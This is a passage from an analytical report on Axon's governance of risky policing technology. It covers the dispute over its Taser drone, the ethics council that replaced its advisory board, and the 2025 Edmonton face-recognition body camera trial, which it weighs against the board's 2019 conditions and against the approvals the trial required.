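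It is debatable whether Axon broke its operating principles. As the board described them in 2019, Axon had to discuss risky products with members before launching them, but the principles set no minimum notice. Smith pointed out that Axon had not launched anything. The former members considered the announcement a breach, and their complaint is fair even if the wording did not clearly prohibit what Axon did. They had spent a year on a limited pilot, then got two days' notice of a much larger plan when they had not yet explained their vote to Axon.

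Smith said he went public because the idea needed debate while people were open to it. He told the Associated Press that if he waited six months, people would forget the pain of Uvalde and concentrate on what could go wrong. But the board's job was to consider what could go wrong. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since even Axon's most optimistic schedule put any product a couple of years away. Axon could have consulted the board first and still held a public debate.

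Smith complained that members had resigned before Axon had "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". He had a point, because Axon had offered to keep consulting them and years of development lay ahead. But Axon had allowed only two days for questions before the announcement.

He also defended the board's lack of power, writing on Reddit that Axon had created it to hear from people sceptical of the police, and that a board with authority over the company would need more members on the other side. That is a coherent reason to keep the board advisory, but it meant that the board's only influence was through consultation, so members had little reason to stay once they could not rely on being consulted.

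### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which replaced the board and the Community Advisory Coalition. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as an independent body that reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found in September 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. Friedman, an outside law professor, had chaired the old board, and his centre had drafted the board's reports.

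The Markup also found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website. The council's work has since reached the public through Axon, which published a council report for 2023 and a broader report for 2024 that also covers the company's community impact team.

The council comes closer than the board did to meeting one of the 42 groups' requests, that Axon's advisers consult survivors of mass incarceration. Its members have included Jeff Taylor and Devon Simmons, reform advocates who have both spent time in prison, and Bertha Purnell, who lost a son to gun violence. It also has several academics who study technology or policing. But none of its listed members holds a position like that of Jennifer Lynch, who directed surveillance litigation at EFF while serving on the old board.

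Former members concluded that ethics boards need to be backed by law. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had served on the board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who had worked with the board, objected to relying on companies to create the bodies that address harms from their own products. When the drone study was published, the Policing Project (2023) quoted Calo as saying that residents, not industry or the police, should decide what robots may do in their communities.

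The board made local legislators' approval a condition of the drone pilot, but Axon was free to ignore that condition. A law could bind police departments regardless of what Axon's advisers said. Legislators might approve armed drones, but they would have to answer to voters for that decision.

### Axon's drones since the pause

Axon remained interested in the Taser drone after the pause. In January 2023 the company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product, and a long way off. Meanwhile, Smith was discussing the idea with teachers and school boards.

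The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon investor that promotes alternatives to violence, proposed that the company stop developing the Taser drone and drop its plans to sell it. Open MIC's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2023) urged shareholders to support the proposal, arguing that Axon had disregarded its own governance procedures and exposed itself to lawsuits. On 31 May 2023 shareholders rejected the proposal by about 46.7 million votes to 7.4 million, with 2.7 million abstentions, according to Axon's *Form 8-K* (2023). PRI, an investor network, puts support at 13.67%, excluding abstentions.

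That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. For some of these machines, Sky-Hero already sold a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In September 2023 an Axon spokesman told The Markup that the company was still exploring the Taser drone in research and development and had none for sale.

Axon had planned to have the finished Taser drone system ready in 2024, but Smith does not mention it in his shareholder letter in Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). He reports that gun deaths between police and the public have fallen nearly 10% from their peak, and points to handheld Tasers and virtual reality training as possible reasons, but cautions that it is too early to claim a direct cause. The omission does not show that Axon has given up on the drone, but the company no longer promotes it as it did in June 2022.

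Axon's other drone business has grown quickly. Dedrone, which Axon bought in 2024, detects and counters other people's drones, and its quarterly revenue passed $100 million in 2026, according to Critical Communications Review (2026). On 5 November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, an American drone maker, and become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reported that the investment would add about 20% to Axon's stake and that the transactions were due to close in late 2026 and early 2027.

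The Skydio deal centres on "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone flies to an emergency and sends back video, often before officers arrive. Axon promotes them as a way to respond faster and reports that some agencies have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65%, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. These are not Taser drones, but Axon designed ION to attach to drones and robots, so if it revived the project, many of its customers might already have drones and trained pilots.

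## Did Axon keep face recognition off its body cameras?

Axon kept face recognition off police body cameras for almost six and a half years, until a field trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, began on 3 December 2025. The trial was consistent with the wording of Smith's 2019 commitment, which covered only sales and only "at this time". But Axon started it without publishing evidence that the software met the board's standard of far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups.

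### How the Edmonton trial worked

Up to 50 officers who already wore body cameras were to use ones with face recognition for the rest of December, in daylight only. The police set out most of the procedure in Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The Associated Press and The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported further details. The steps were:

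1. An officer who is answering a call or starting an investigation switches the camera to active recording, which also raises the resolution of the video.
2. Face recognition starts automatically. The system compares the faces of everyone within 13 feet (four metres) of the camera with police mugshots.
3. The officer gets no alert if the software finds a resemblance. The police called this "Silent Mode".
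4. Later, officers with training in face recognition check the possible matches.
5. The system deletes images that match nobody. After the trial the police delete any remaining stills, but they keep the original video under their usual rules.

The software looked for about 7,000 people. One watch list held 6,341 people whom the police had marked with a caution such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk". Another held 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime, such as murder, aggravated assault or robbery. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, told the Associated Press that the company wanted to target "folks with serious offenses". That fits the shorter list better than the longer one, whose cautions came from people's previous dealings with the police.

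A longer list also produces more false positives, because the software has more chances to find a lookalike. Suppose, using invented figures, that it wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. A passer-by compared with ten murder suspects would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, but with 7,065 people on the list the chance would be about 1 in 140. If 50 officers each recorded 100 faces a day, the short list would produce one false match every 20 days and the long list about 35 every day.

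Axon does not make its own face recognition model, and it declined to tell the Associated Press whose model it was using. CBC News later obtained documents showing that the supplier was Corsight AI, an Israeli company. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to run the trial for three more weeks in January. It is unclear whether they got the extension. Without it, the software worked for only about three weeks.

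### Did the trial fall under the letter's ban?

The 42 groups had asked for a ban on real-time face recognition. Edmonton's officers got no alerts from the software during encounters, which removed one danger the groups had described, that an officer might overreact to an alert. But according to the police, the software ran while the camera was recording, and only the human review came later. The software therefore checked bystanders' faces against a police list, even if no one saw the results at the time.

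The trial was a step towards the product that the groups wanted Axon never to offer, because the police did not plan to keep the delay permanently. They wrote that the trial would test whether the technology could "make officers aware" of people with safety flags. Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent who presented the trial, said that in future the technology could help officers detect a potentially dangerous person nearby and call for assistance.

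Martin said the system was meant for calls and investigations, not for officers walking through a crowd, and Biometric Update described the trial as "operator-initiated" face recognition. This limited its use, but less strictly than the board had discussed in 2019, when it expected an officer to start each match and thought a department could require a spoken reason. In Edmonton, starting a recording was enough to have everyone nearby checked.

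Officers also have other reasons to record. Alberta, whose capital is Edmonton, made body cameras compulsory for its police in 2023 as a transparency measure. The Edmonton Police Service says the cameras are for encounters that are, or could become, matters of investigation or law enforcement. If face recognition runs whenever a camera records, officers who follow that policy faithfully will scan more bystanders. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, warned in an opinion piece that police might scan passers-by "without knowledge or consent", as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported.

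Deleting the stills only partly protects those passers-by, because their faces remain in the stored video, which police could search again if the rules allowed it. The board had foreseen this in 2019, when it asked Axon to keep face matching out of Evidence.com as well as off the cameras.

### Axon's reasons for testing again

Smith wrote on 2 December 2025 that Axon had never stopped its laboratory research. He argued that since 2019 the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and the frameworks for overseeing it had become clearer, while police still wanted tools to solve crimes. He called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a launch. Axon chose Edmonton because it was a long-standing partner that had already used face recognition, and because the company wanted to begin where use of the technology was expanding. Axon would use what it learned in later evaluations,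 including in the United States.

There is a good argument for some kind of field trial, because laboratory tests cannot fully show how face recognition performs with a moving officer, low winter sun and people in hats and scarves. Without trying it on a body camera, nobody can find out whether it meets the board's standard. A trial without alerts is also safer than one in which officers act on the results.

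But Axon could have begun with volunteers instead of members of the public. It could have put some of their photographs on a mock watch list and asked them all to walk past officers' cameras. The testers would have known who everyone was, so they could have counted both false positives and false negatives. In Edmonton, reviewers could compare a flagged face with a mugshot, but they had no sure way to confirm the match if nobody had taken the passer-by's name. They would also have had trouble spotting people on the list whom the software had missed.

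Smith also cited opinion polls, including one by the Pew Research Center in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74% thought it could help solve crimes faster. These answers show that people expect the technology to be useful, but not that they want it on body cameras. Edmonton's lists were also of people the police considered dangerous or wanted, not missing people.

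Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and show that face recognition had improved since the board judged it too unreliable. He also wanted local legislators to deliberate first, because he said the decision was not one for police agencies alone and "certainly not" for vendors.

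Smith's post contains no error rates, so readers have little way to check his claim about accuracy. Axon also qualified the claim in a statement to the Associated Press, acknowledging that distance, lighting and angle affect all face recognition systems and "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals".

Axon had promised in 2019 to wait for its ethics board's deliberations, but that board no longer existed. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the council that replaced it. He did not say what the council had advised or whether it supported the trial.

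### Who had to approve the trial?

Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy impact assessment on 2 December, the day before they began using the cameras. The law requires one for projects that collect highly sensitive personal data. McLeod said the police should have had her approval before they started. She told CBC News that the law has "no exception" for pilots, and warned that her review might not be finished before the trial ended.

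The police replied that the regulations require the "submission" of an assessment but do not require them to wait for a response. McLeod's remark about pilots does not fully address this argument, because the police accepted that the rule applied to them and disputed only what it required. Their reading may be right, but an assessment that arrives a day before a month-long trial gives the commissioner almost no chance to prevent harm.

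The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, sided with the police. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said it had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections because the project was only a proof of concept to collect data. The public could hardly have learned of this review from the commission's minutes. Edmonton Police Commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 18 September contain no item on face recognition and record that the commission's technology committee did not meet that month. The commission held a closed session that day and may have discussed the project there. The October minutes mention an update from the technology committee but not its subject.

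Kate Robertson, a researcher and former lawyer at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies technology and human rights, raised a more basic objection, arguing that the trial had no legal basis. Henderson disputes this. In its privacy assessment, the force acknowledged that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits how it can collect biometric data, but maintained that strict controls would make face recognition on body cameras lawful. The Charter protects people against unreasonable search and seizure, and the disagreement is partly about whether police may run a face recognition search on someone they have no reason to suspect. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes Robertson as calling the project "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada.

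The provincial government told Global News (*‘Need to do things differently’*, 2026) that police services make their own decisions about testing new technologies, within existing privacy law, criminal law and the Charter. McLeod told the same outlet that Alberta's new privacy laws, which permit automated systems, lack rights she had recommended, such as the right to object to the systems' use or to appeal.

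### The trial against the board's 2019 conditions

**Reliability and equal performance.** The public evidence does not show that the Edmonton system met this condition, and Axon's admission about darker-skinned people is evidence that it did not. Corsight's record elsewhere is mixed. Police in Essex, England, temporarily paused live face recognition with its software after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias. Biometric Update also reported that Corsight had received a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment. Neither fact shows the software's error rate by race or sex on a moving body camera.

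Axon relies partly on human review, which it promises for every match. A careful reviewer can reject many false positives, but some will get through, and more of these will affect any group that the software wrongly flags more often. This is a particular concern in Edmonton. Temitope Oriola, a University of Alberta criminologist, described the police force's relationship with Indigenous and Black residents as sometimes "frosty", especially after officers fatally shot a member of the South Sudanese community in 2024.

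The board wanted error rates in place of "accuracy", with an explicit choice between false positives and false negatives. Smith made such a choice but attached no numbers to it. He promised to make misidentification extremely unlikely, even if the system then missed some people on the list. This choice also increases the risk to officers, whose safety was the police's main reason for the trial. An officer who comes to rely on the alerts may relax around a dangerous person the software has missed.

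The board would not endorse a product that customers could alter completely. Under Smith's principles, Axon tunes the system, but each police agency chooses its own watch list. He asked for "clear and transparent processes" for adding and keeping names, but did not say how serious the reason for adding someone had to be. A department could therefore use a much broader list than Edmonton's.

Of the conditions, Edmonton's trial most clearly failed the one requiring **an open, democratic process**. The police announced the trial one day before it began, and the commission's public minutes did not mention its review. When the board later designed a pilot for the Taser drone, it required local legislators to authorise the pilot. That weakens a defence Axon could offer, that a month's test is not the adoption of a technology.

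Smith accepted the principle that benefits must outweigh costs and risks. But the police planned to evaluate the safety benefits only after the trial, and the trial could provide little direct evidence of them. Because officers received no alerts, nobody could observe whether an alert made them safer or led them to use more force. The trial could show only that the software sometimes recognised people, which is necessary for a benefit but doesn't prove there is one.

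The trial did best in its attention to real policing and real equipment, since working officers wore the cameras on ordinary shifts in Edmonton in December. Martin said the police would consider the cold and the light in judging the results, and the week-long outage was a useful finding about reliability. But the trial ran only in daylight, and police also work at night, when cameras perform worst.

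### After the trial

The police had said the commission and the Chief's Committee would review the results and consider further testing in 2026. Henderson expected the police to issue a report before taking any further action. The Edmonton Police Commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 February contain no results from the trial. In mid-April, Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that McLeod was still reviewing the project and that the documents obtained by CBC News included wording that could allow sensitive data to be shared. As of early December 2026, no trial report or finding by McLeod appears to be public, and neither Axon nor the police appear to have announced a further deployment.

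On 24 October 2026, Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. A "Pro" version has an extra lens for scanning driving licences, so that officers can check for warrants without returning to their cars. Axon did not mention face recognition in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the camera could run it or whether Axon intends to add it.

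Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, has been more cautious in public. It told the Associated Press in December 2025 that it could put face recognition into police body cameras but, on ethical grounds, had "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification". It did not rule out doing so later. This is close to the position Axon took in 2019, and customers have no more assurance that Motorola will keep to it than they had with Axon.
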